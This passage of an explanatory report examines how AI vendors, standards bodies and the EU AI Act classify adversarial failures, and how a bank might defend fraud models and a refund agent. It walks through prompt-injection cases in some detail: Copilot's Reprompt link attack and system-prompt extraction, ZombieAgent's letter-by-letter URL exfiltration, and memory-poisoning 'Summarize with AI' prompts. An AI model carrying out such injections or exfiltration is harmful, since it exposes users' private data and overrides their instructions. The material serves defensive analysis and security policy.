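| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Nova 2 Lite, one of Amazon's lighter models, had the lowest attack success rate, about 8%, in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. It had done relatively badly on single messages, so a buyer who chose by that score would have passed it over.

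Switching on reasoning, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it replies, cut the success rate of attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast in longer conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. This result covers only one model.

### Which predictions held

Developers can reduce these failures through training and measurement, as the performance view holds. Image classifiers became more robust and more accurate at the same time, and attacks succeed within 15 attempts less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. The evidence is weaker for the optimistic version of the view, in which robustness is a by-product of better models. Models of similar age differ by a factor of 40 on Gray Swan's tracker, which suggests that how much a developer works on the problem matters more than general progress.

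People who saw adversarial examples as a security problem correctly predicted that published defences would fail once somebody seriously attacked them, but not every defence fails as soon as an attacker makes an effort. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of spending.

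FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and describes its standard as a minimum, so a more inventive attacker might still succeed. But a developer can evidently make an attack hundreds of times more expensive. Such protection need not carry over from one kind of failure to another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20% of injection tests, even though testers found no universal jailbreak for it.

The results are mixed for the system view. Safeguards around the model reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt, VentureBeat reports, but for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface they left the attacker with more than a 50% chance of success. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, who says that lists of permitted commands have sometimes made attacks easier because the agent already had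 approval for the commands the attacker needed. He still wants organisations to focus on limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

An attack may also remain profitable after its success rate falls. In the earlier example, where each attempt costs one cent and each success earns $10, attacking is profitable if more than 0.1% of attempts succeed. The success rate for a single attempt fell from 0.5% with Opus 4.8 to 0.2% with Opus 5. An error budget would count this as a 60% improvement, but a thousand attempts would still cost the attacker $10 and bring in $20. Another 60% reduction would turn that profit into a loss.

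## How vendors, standards and laws classify these failures

Even if a new way to fool a model rarely succeeds, the company that learns of it has to decide whether the report goes to the security team, whether the finder gets a reward and how urgent a fix is. Standards bodies and legislators make similar decisions when they write definitions and duties. Most of them classify particular failures by what each one lets an attacker do, and don't address whether adversarial examples in general are a performance problem or a security problem.

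### What AI vendors accept

Many software companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and which flaws count. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. It found that 40% ran a bug bounty, while 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw. The 48 vendors that mentioned AI vulnerabilities put some type of issue in or out of scope 140 times, including these:

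| How the policy describes the issue | Mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|
| By the security goal it violates, such as control over who can see data | 32 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 10 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 7 | 14% |

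Some of these percentages are based on very few policies. The 80% for adversarial examples means four policies accepted them and one did not. The low figure for jailbreaks may also be misleading, since a vendor that receives many unwanted jailbreak reports has more reason to mention jailbreaks in its policy.

Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is large. Suppose someone gets a shop's chatbot to reveal another customer's order. They could report this as a prompt injection or, naming the harm, as unauthorised access to customer data. No policy in the sample ruled out unauthorised access to data. If failures are classified by harm, it doesn't matter whether the attacker got the data through a database command or a sentence addressed to a language model.

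Eight vendors excluded issues without a demonstrable impact on security, seven excluded behaviour they regarded as expected, and five excluded issues that nobody could reproduce reliably. The last criterion is poorly suited to attacks on language models, which may work only occasionally. If an injection works once in 50 independent attempts, a vendor's employee who tries it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing it fail every time, but an attacker who sends it to thousands of people will succeed many times.

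A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI vulnerabilities. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no rule about them but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Only seven vendors explicitly rejected all reports of AI flaws, and one of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for conventional flaws, nine usually paid more and four paid less.

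### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft has published more detail than most vendors, and its rules explicitly cover adversarial examples. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early version of these rules as a guide for Microsoft staff who sort reports about machine learning. They limited it to deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix. They wrote that an adversarial perturbation does not necessarily give an attacker unauthorised access, and that it "compromises the model's classification performance". Their examples include getting a malicious file past a detector and flooding administrators with false alarms. They therefore describe the fault much as the performance view does, but still direct it to the people who handle security reports.

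The company's security response centre later published a table of severities. In the version of November 2024, Microsoft listed prompt injection and "input perturbation", which it said was also known as adversarial examples, and rated them in exactly the same way:

| What the attack allows | Severity |
|---|---|
| Taking another user's data or using their privileges, with no action by that user | Critical |
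| The same, but the user has to do something, such as click a link | Important |
| Influencing the model's output and nothing more | Content-related issue, assessed separately |

When a model follows text that it should only have read, Microsoft classifies the mistake by its effect and by whether the user has to act first. For example, an email might tell an agent to send an invoice to a stranger. If the agent processes new mail by itself and sends the invoice, the flaw is critical. If the user has to click a link before anything happens, it is important. If the email only puts a false sentence into the agent's summary, Microsoft treats the result as a content problem.

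The bounty rules follow the same logic. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, covers the consumer version of its assistant and excludes prompt injections "that do not have a security impact on users other than the attacker". It also excludes attempts to reveal the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. It pays up to $8,000 for manipulating a model's response, the same maximum as for cross-site scripting, a common web flaw, and up to $30,000 for code injection. A report that fits several categories receives the highest single award, so a prompt injection that also lets the attacker run code may earn far more than one that does not.

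In February and March 2026, Microsoft used the same exclusion in a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. Unlike the consumer programme, that bounty paid nothing for flaws of moderate severity.

### The Copilot dispute of January 2026

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, tested these rules by reporting several problems in Copilot, but Microsoft declined to treat them as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, a company that sells security services, he used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt. He also ran commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment, and got around its limits on file types by encoding a blocked file as text, pasting it in and having Copilot rebuild it during the session.

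Microsoft puts a report out of scope if no security boundary has been crossed, if the effect is limited to the finder's own environment, or if the information revealed can be seen with few privileges, according to an explanation quoted by Mynavi News, a Japanese site that summarised BleepingComputer's report on the dispute. These were among the reasons Russell's reports did not qualify.

Another researcher agreed with Russell that the file trick was a vulnerability. Others thought it was just poor input checking, and that reporting such cases one by one was the wrong approach. Some experts considered Copilot's behaviour a known limitation of language models, which do not reliably separate instructions from data.

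Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the fault had to lie in Microsoft's checks. This is a good answer to people who call the behaviour unavoidable, but a weaker answer to Microsoft's own argument, because a vendor may be able to prevent behaviour that crosses no security boundary. For example, a shop can stop its chatbot from writing poems, even though writing them isn't a vulnerability.

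The file trick is harder to judge because its seriousness depends on why Microsoft blocked those files. If the block was meant to protect Microsoft's servers or other customers, getting around it could matter a great deal. If Microsoft blocked the files because Copilot handled them badly, getting around the block affects only the person who uploads the file. Revealing a system prompt raises a similar question. According to TecnetOne, the security project OWASP does not consider this a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains secrets or if the product relies on it to enforce security rules.

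In the same month, Microsoft accepted and fixed another attack on Copilot, called Reprompt, which The Hacker News described in *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). A Copilot link can contain a question, which Copilot answers when somebody opens the link. The attacker put instructions in place of the question and sent the link to a victim. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attacker told Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot was also told to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server. These could request the victim's location or recent files, and each could build on Copilot's last answer. This continued after the victim closed the chat.

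The Hacker News attributes Reprompt to the same difficulty in separating instructions from data. Reprompt differed from Russell's findings in that it let a stranger obtain another person's data. Microsoft's handling of the two was therefore consistent with its published rules.

But the rules also make the classification depend on how far the finder has taken the attack. In January 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft first rated as low severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, he then demonstrated that an attacker could use it to steal sensitive data, including login codes. Microsoft reconsidered, although the product was no more exposed than before the demonstration, and had patched the flaw by July.

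A harmless-looking disclosure can also help someone find a serious flaw. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that researchers at the security company Varonis found by repeatedly asking Copilot about itself. The chain allowed data theft and received a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A report containing only Copilot's answers about itself might well have been ruled out of scope.

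### Where other vendors draw the line

Vendors differ most over jailbreaks. In the policies collected for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Google rejected jailbreak reports because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. Only the first reason concerns whether a jailbreak crosses a security boundary. A flaw that nobody can fully fix may still expose other people's data, which gives a vendor more reason to want reports of it. Google accepted reports of abuse through a separate reward programme.

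OpenAI made a similar argument about repairs, writing that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". It took reports of them through a separate channel that paid no rewards. This could leave a gap in bounty coverage for products built on another company's model. In its Copilot rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI, whose bounty at that time did not pay for model issues.

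Anthropic, by contrast, invited reports about the safety of its models and paid for universal jailbreaks. In effect, its security programme protected the models' refusals. These positions date from August 2025 and may have changed, because 46 vendors had by then revised their rules on AI 205 times.

Google's point about the user's own session applies well to a chatbot that someone has tricked into swearing, but less well to one tricked into giving instructions for making a weapon, because the people at risk are not users of the chatbot. Vendors' rules mostly ignore this kind of harm. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the recorded incidents that involved vendors in the sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. Many of those incidents had no attacker, so it would be odd to call them security failures, but a vendor's security programme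 may be the only place where an outsider can report them.

### Catalogues and standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, which can be to make a system unavailable, extract private information or violate the system's integrity. Evasion attacks on classifiers belong in the last group. For generative models, NIST adds a fourth objective, enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. Jailbreaks therefore count as attacks even when the attacker sees nobody else's data.

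NIST classifies these failures differently from the vendors partly because it wants researchers and engineers to use the same words for the same attacks, and does not have to decide which reports deserve a reward or a fix.

Each entry in the CVE list identifies a flaw in a product that users may need to update, so someone has to decide which flaws qualify. Product owners generally make that decision, which means Microsoft's view of what counts as a boundary largely determines which Copilot flaws get a number. Several prompt injection chains from 2026 have one, including CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) and a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-24299) that Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes. The model's general tendency to follow the wrong text fits the list much less well, because it is not a flaw in one version of one product.

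People who agree that a flaw is a vulnerability may still disagree about how serious it is. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) describes an attack that combined a prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. Varonis, which found it, called it critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, partly because the victim had to click a link.

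Conventional vulnerability scoring systems may be poorly suited to adversarial attacks. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four of them to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and model extraction. The scores varied little between types of attack, so they would do little to help a security team decide what to fix first. However, three language models contributed to the assessments, which could account for some of the uniformity.

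Marking an entry as fixed can also mean less for prompt injection than for SQL injection because, as the NCSC warns, prompt injection has no complete fix. Vendors can only close particular routes. A leak like EchoLeak needs private data, untrusted content and a way to send the data out. Embrace The Red, using Simon Willison's phrase, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft 365 Copilot has the first two by default because it is designed to read email and shared documents, so the obvious place to stop a leak is the outgoing connection.

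Attackers then look for another way to get the data out. The Hacker News describes an attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, that supplies a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT spells out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in order. A vendor can block this too, and may be justified in calling it "fixed", but attackers can still instruct the model as easily as before.

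The European standards body ETSI has based a standard for reporting AI security incidents on the scheme by Bieringer and colleagues. The scheme records vulnerabilities and incidents separately. A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit to cause an incident, and an incident requires actual harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of legal rights. If several companies use the same weak model, one vulnerability can lead to several incidents. An adversarial example that a researcher finds in a laboratory can be recorded as a vulnerability before any incident occurs, if someone could do harm with it.

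The mistakes of the program that sorts holiday photographs are therefore not vulnerabilities if none of them could cause any of the listed harms. Bieringer and colleagues also exclude unethical uses of AI that involve no attacker, which they consider fundamentally different from security incidents. They consider AI vulnerabilities fundamentally different from conventional ones too, and recommend a governing body for them like the one that oversees the CVE list. They have left severity scores for later, and in early 2026 they were still collecting experts' views on how to extend the scheme to agents.

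### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, the article treats the three as related but covers different failures in separate paragraphs.

One paragraph of the Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and mentions technical redundancy, including backup plans, as a way to achieve robustness. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples. It requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to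 make a mistake".

The word "designed" separates two failures that Ford and colleagues regard as one. If image compression makes a high-risk system misread a photograph, that is an error under the first of these paragraphs, but if a person changes the same photograph on purpose and gets the same wrong answer, it is a cybersecurity matter. The provider may still be able to address both with one measure, such as training on noisy images, since the Act does not require separate ones.

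Unlike Microsoft's table, the cybersecurity paragraph covers an attacker who changes a system's output without obtaining anyone's data or using anyone's privileges. This is sensible for a system that ranks job applicants, because a wrong ranking is the harm. The paragraph is also compatible with the system view, since it allows measures that prevent, detect, respond to, resolve or control attacks. A provider could argue that a second check on suspicious applications is a better response than a more robust model.

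The wording is less clear when applied to people who are supposed to use the system. A job applicant is allowed to upload a CV, but not to hide instructions in it. Whether an applicant who does so is an "unauthorised third party" may depend on whether authorisation refers to sending the file or to influencing the result. The reference to designed inputs suggests that the second reading is intended.

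The Act also leaves out many of the systems that attackers care about most. Its credit assessment category explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires adversarial testing as part of model evaluation and lists cybersecurity protection as a separate duty. Under that article, searching for jailbreaks is therefore closer to model evaluation than to a security audit.

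None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### What counts as crossing a boundary

In practice, most of these rules treat a wrong output as a vulnerability when it lets someone cross a security boundary the product is supposed to enforce. The boundary may be between one user's data and another's, or between what a stranger may request and what the account holder may do. CERT/CC similarly defines a vulnerability in terms of an explicit or implicit security policy. The same mistake by the same model can therefore be a content issue in one product and a critical flaw in another. This test also lets a company accept a report without first settling what causes adversarial examples.

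A failure's classification can change even if the product doesn't, because users can make the failure more severe by connecting other accounts in the settings. TechRadar explains that in the CoSnitch attack, an attacker could at first reach only what the victim had shared with Copilot in their sessions. Once the victim connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, the same malicious instructions could collect email addresses, passwords and files.

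The test is also hard to apply when the harm depends on a person's action. Suppose a hidden sentence in an email makes an assistant report the wrong bank account number for an invoice, and the user pays a thief. The assistant revealed no data and made no payment, so under Microsoft's table the attacker has only influenced its output. But the user has lost as much as if the assistant had made the transfer.

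Companies already use a milder form of this. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, attached to "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button sends the assistant a prompt that instructs it to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This can affect later conversations about health or finance, and the user may never notice. No data leaves the account, and advertisers have always tried to influence people, but the company has written to the memory of another person's assistant without permission, which looks a lot like crossing a boundary. Microsoft has added protections against such prompts.

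Another weakness is that the vendor usually decides what it has promised. It can turn a vulnerability into expected behaviour by rewriting its documentation, and the public may have no way to object. For example, Microsoft's rules for the 365 Copilot bounty exclude flaws in agents that a customer designed insecurely. This exclusion is reasonable if the customer ignored clear advice, but less so if the safe design was hard to find. Legal duties such as those in Article 15 limit a vendor's freedom to define its own promises, but only for the systems they cover.

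The test is hardest to apply when the model itself is the boundary, as in a malware detector or a face-recognition check. Every malicious file that gets through has crossed the boundary, but no vendor promises to catch them all. Suppose a vendor promises to catch 99%. A single missed file is an error within that promise. A piece of text that makes any malicious file look harmless is a different kind of failure, even though each file that uses it is also just one missed file. If one malicious file in 20 used the trick, the detector would catch only about 94%, and the rate would keep falling as more criminals learned of it. An average rate is therefore not enough to classify failures in such products, and the vendor also has to say whether the rate should hold against someone who is trying to break it.

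## What this means for engineering AI systems

A bank's fraud detector raises the same difficulty as a malware detector, and the team that builds it has to protect it now, whatever researchers eventually decide about adversarial examples. Suppose that the bank's model gives each card payment a risk score. The bank approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the ones in between to investigators. (The bank is imaginary, and so are its figures.)

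### Start with the ordinary flaws

An intruder who can change the settings or training data of a bank's fraud model can defeat it without an adversarial example. They could raise the score at which the bank blocks payments, add a shop to the list of trusted sellers, or mark old frauds as legitimate before the next training run. The team therefore starts by checking who can access the model, its training data and the service that returns its scores. Flaws in access control usually have known fixes, and they account for more of the recorded problems than attacks on models do.

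Raff and colleagues suggest a simple way to protect training data. When a bank's investigator labels a payment as fraud, software computes a digital signature from the payment and the label together. Changing either one later makes the signature invalid, and the bank can go back to an earlier copy. The bank has to manage the signing keys, and a dishonest investigator can still sign a wrong label, so important cases may need two people.

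### Who gains, and what can they change?

It is easy to see who gains when the model wrongly approves a payment. The harder part of the threat model is working out which inputs the thief controls. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a set of tests for fraud and credit models, separate the fields that a fraudster fills in from records that only the institution can edit. The bank's list might look like this:

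| Input to the model | Can a thief change it? |
|---|---|
| Amount, time and shop | Yes |
| Delivery address | Yes, but the goods have to reach the thief |
| The card's past payments | The thief can add new ones but not remove old ones |
| Recent frauds at the same card terminal | Hardly, and the thief can't see the number |
| The bank's own rating of the customer | No |

The thief also has to find out which payments the model approves, which is much harder with a fraud model than with an image classifier. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that every attempt requires a stolen or cloned card. The model compares each payment with the card's history, so it can approve a payment on one card and reject the same payment on another. Even when a payment is approved, the thief learns little at first, because an investigator may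 review it later and block the card. The bank also keeps updating the model.

Suppose a stolen card costs $10 and the bank locks a card after three suspicious payments. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would then use up 334 cards, which cost $3,340. That is too much to spend on a single purchase but cheap for a method that works on thousands of cards. Lunghi and colleagues treat the number of cards an attacker would need as an open research question.

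*FRAUD-RLA* (2025), a paper on attacking card fraud detection, likewise calls query attacks "exceptionally challenging" in this field. Training a substitute model is also difficult, because the thief would need labelled fraud data. But unlike someone attacking an image classifier, the thief doesn't have to keep the payment close to an original, and can use any combination of amount, time and shop that brings in money.

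All this would change if the bank sold its scores to online shops, because a thief could then register a shop, send made-up payments and read the exact score for each without using up any cards. The team should therefore write a separate threat model for each way of accessing the model.

### Controls and what they cost

Checking a customer's identity before a payment reaches the model makes each attempt to fool it harder. The bank can ask customers to confirm unusual payments in its app, so that a thief needs the phone as well as the card. Raff and colleagues suggest barriers such as signing up with a credit card or using a security key, and add that getting past the barrier should be harder than fooling the model. Requiring a credit card would not be enough here, because card thieves have plenty of them. The main drawback of identity checks is that some honest customers give up on the purchase.

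Query limits slow down anyone searching for a weakness. Besides locking cards, the bank can tell the shop that a payment failed without giving the score or the reason. A thief with hundreds of cards can get around a limit on each card, so the bank also has to count attempts from the same device. These limits sometimes lock honest customers' cards when they travel.

A rule written by hand still works when the model is wrong. For example, a bank might hold for a day any transfer above $1,000 to a new recipient. Thieves who learn of the rule will send $999 several times, so a limit on the daily total sent to new recipients would be better. Raff and colleagues consider such loopholes easier to find in a handwritten rule than in a model, because the rule's designer can reason through them. But the rules need maintenance, and they will delay a customer who is paying a builder for the first time.

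Regular retraining limits how long a discovered weakness stays useful. If the bank retrains every three months and each new version removes the weakness, a thief who finds it at a random moment can use it for about six and a half weeks on average. Raff and colleagues call quarterly retraining slow, but report that changes between versions can make attacks much less successful. The team has to test every new version. Lunghi and colleagues warn that the newest data can disproportionately affect a retrained model, which gives fraudsters a chance to influence it with their own payments.

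In an audit, investigators get trusted labels for randomly chosen payments, for example by phoning the cardholders. This covers payments the model confidently approved, which is where successful attacks would be. But fraud is so rare that an audit can easily miss it. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, 1,700 of them fraudulent, and the model misses 150 of the frauds. A random sample of 3,000 approved payments has about a 64% chance of containing none of those 150, and checking the sample takes 500 hours at ten minutes per payment. Cardholder complaints reveal missed frauds with far less work, though often weeks later.

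Human approval can stop the payments that would do the most harm. But if the bank uses only the model's score to choose which payments to review, a payment that fools the model gets a low score and never reaches an investigator. Choosing some payments by amount or recipient is safer. Reviewing even 1% of a million payments a day would take more than 100 full-time investigators at five minutes per payment, so the bank has to reserve approval for a small number of consequential payments.

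### Is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues' break-even formula tends to favour a robust model at a bank, because errors under attack can be expensive. But the formula uses accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance when fraud is rare. In a public dataset that Zeng and colleagues used, only 0.17% of card payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be 99.83% accurate.

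They use a score called PR-AUC instead. It combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) with recall (the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags) across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that ranks payments at random scores about the same as the share of fraudulent payments in the data.

The table gives the average scores of a small neural network in three runs. The attacker could change only fields that a real attacker might control. Clipping is a simple form of input validation that cuts extreme values back to a normal range.

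| Data | Ordinary model, no attack | Ordinary model, attacked | With adversarial training, attacked | With clipping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training made the biggest difference on the loan data. About a fifth of those borrowers defaulted, so the attack had left the ordinary model worse than random ranking. The attack did little damage in the first place on the online payments. Clipping did not help on any of the three datasets and lowered the scores on two, possibly because unusual values are evidence of fraud and clipping removes them.

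These results are encouraging for adversarial training but not conclusive. On two datasets, the adversarially trained model scored higher under attack than the ordinary model did when it was not attacked. The training may have improved the model in other ways, or the attack, which took only ten steps, may have been too weak. The limit on the attacker's changes was also statistical and did not reflect what those changes would cost a thief.

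Lunghi and colleagues describe the risk on both sides. A bank that underrates the threat is exposed to the next effective attack, while a bank that overrates it pays all the time, through false alarms or ordinary frauds that a more accurate model would have caught. The case for a robust model is strongest under any of these conditions:

- Attackers can get a copy of the model.
- Attackers can try as often as they like, and the operator can't tell them from ordinary users.
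- Nothing else checks the answer before it does irreversible harm, as with an instant transfer or an unattended face-recognition gate.
- One working method would earn an attacker enough to justify a long search.

The imaginary bank clearly meets the last condition. It may meet the third for instant transfers but not for card payments, which it can often reverse. It could therefore train a robust model for transfers and keep the ordinary model, which is more accurate, for card payments.

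Raff and colleagues note that a defence built on knowledge of the particular problem can be stronger and cost less than a general one. For example, a thief may first make a few small purchases with a stolen card so that it looks as if the owner is using it. The bank could restrict its fraud model so that small recent purchases never lower the risk score, much as some malware detectors ignore harmless text. However, the bank would lose some evidence that a customer is genuine.

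### Testing with payments that could exist

An attack designed for images will change a bank's records in impossible ways. For example, the standard formula gives a monthly instalment of $332.14 for a loan of $10,000 at 1% interest a month over 36 months. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the instalment no longer matches the amount, and an ordinary check rejects the record before it reaches the model.

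A tester could run the attack anyway and discard the impossible records afterwards. Zeng and colleagues compared this with an attack that repairs the record after every step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. In a third version, the attack also had to leave alone any field that a real attacker couldn't change. They counted the valid records on which the model changed its answer:

| Data | Impossible records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, and limited to the attacker's fields |
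|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, a tester who used the first method would have found the model almost perfectly safe. The third method changed the answer on about one test record in ten. It seems odd that restricting the attacker raised the count. In fact, the total number of changed answers stayed about the same, at roughly 2,830, but leaving the institution's fields alone kept all of those records valid. (The counts include changes in both directions, so some are false alarms, which a fraudster would not want.)

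For the online payments, the restriction removed nearly all successful attacks, because the model relied mostly on fields that the attacker couldn't change. This suggests that the bank can reduce the risk without a robust model by giving more weight to fields like the card's history and less to fields like the amount, as long as the model still catches enough fraud.

The choice of attack also matters. Many banks use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Attacks that follow a gradient don't work on them, so a failed gradient attack is no evidence that such a model is safe. Zeng and colleagues used a black-box attack to compare three types of model. On the online payments, the neural network ranked as the most robust and the trees as the least, but discarding the impossible records reversed that order.

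The team should also attack the whole system with test cards. A weakness in the model matters less if confirmation in the app stops the payment, but more if testers find a type of payment that skips this step.

Monitoring continues the tests after release. The bank would look for one device trying several cards with slightly different amounts, or for a group of unrelated cards with very similar approved payments. Raff and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour with what the operator knows about the customer. They give the example of a translation service user who seems to live in France but requests many language pairs, none of which includes French. That user may be copying the model or may have an innocent reason, so staff have to follow up on such cases. Monitoring also requires the bank to store and protect more data about its customers.

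### When the bank adds an agent

Suppose the bank also wants a language model assistant that reads customers' messages about disputed payments, looks up their accounts and issues refunds. A customer's message could contain a prompt injection that makes the assistant refund money the bank doesn't owe.

The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. While working on a dispute, the assistant could read only that customer's account and refund only the disputed payment, to the original card. Its permission would expire when the case closed.

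Permission to use a tool does not cover everything the tool can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends enforcing limits as close as possible to where an action takes effect. At the bank, the payment system itself should reject an oversized refund, whatever the assistant requests. The limits take work to define, and OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct work can drive staff to tools with less oversight.

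Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test for the design as a whole. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can "change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions. The refund assistant needs all three, so the bank has to give something up. It could replace free-text messages with a multiple-choice form, which would keep out strangers' instructions but lose the details of unusual disputes. It could cut off the assistant's access to accounts, but the assistant would then be of little use. The most practical choice is probably to have the assistant prepare each refund and an investigator approve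 it.

The rule builds on software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the extension to other harmful actions and called the rule the best practical advice available without reliable defences. But he later objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change something can do harm even without private data. If the bank let an assistant freeze any card on request, an attacker could use it to freeze strangers' cards without seeing their accounts.

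The security researcher Ariel Fogel also considers the rule useful but incomplete. According to Poireault, Fogel said that research had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties, and that some agents' own output had changed the limits of the isolated environment meant to contain them.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and does not cover less serious results, such as false information in an answer. At the bank, false information could still cost money. A customer's message might cause the assistant to describe a dishonest claim as well documented, and a hurried investigator might approve it. The approval screen should therefore show the amount, the recipient and the original payment record, taken directly from the bank's systems rather than the assistant's summary.

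### What the classification changes

The controls are much the same whether the bank calls a fooled model a performance problem or a security problem. The classification has a larger effect on who does the work and when they stop:

| | Handled as a performance problem | Handled as a security problem |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Data science team | Security team |
| Metric | Average cost of missed frauds and false alarms | What it costs a thief to find a working method, and how often they can reuse it |
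| Ready for release when | Errors on recent payments stay within the budget | Testers with an agreed amount of time and money find no repeatable method |
| Response to a report | Add the case to the data for the next training run | Reproduce it, look for variants and contain it now |
| Fixed when | The error rate is back within the budget | The method and close variants no longer help a thief |

A fraud detector needs both an error budget and a vulnerability process. With only an error budget, a bank may ignore a trick that thieves have just started to use, because it hardly affects the average error rate. If the bank relied on a vulnerability process alone, it would have to open a case for each of the 150 frauds that the model misses every day, most of which have nothing in common.

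Someone also needs to decide which process applies. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, reports that many organisations struggle to say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision. The bank could give this decision to the head of card payments, who answers for fraud losses and can assign work to both teams. Otherwise, each team may leave a report for the other to handle, which could easily happen at the companies where Mink and colleagues' participants hardly knew the security staff.

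### How a report moves between the two processes

Suppose the model usually misses 150 frauds a day and its error budget allows 170. A cardholder disputes a $400 payment to an electronics shop. One missed fraud is an ordinary error, so the case goes to the data science team. An investigator then finds 11 more missed frauds from the same day, all on different cards, each a few minutes after a $2 donation to charity. Even if all 12 are on top of the usual 150, the total is 162, still within the budget.

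The team first checks whether the donation causes the failure by trying the same purchase on test cards, with and without a donation. One payment in ten gets through without a donation, and six in ten get through with one. A thief can make a donation at will, repeat the trick on any card and profit from it, so the report goes to the security team as a vulnerability.

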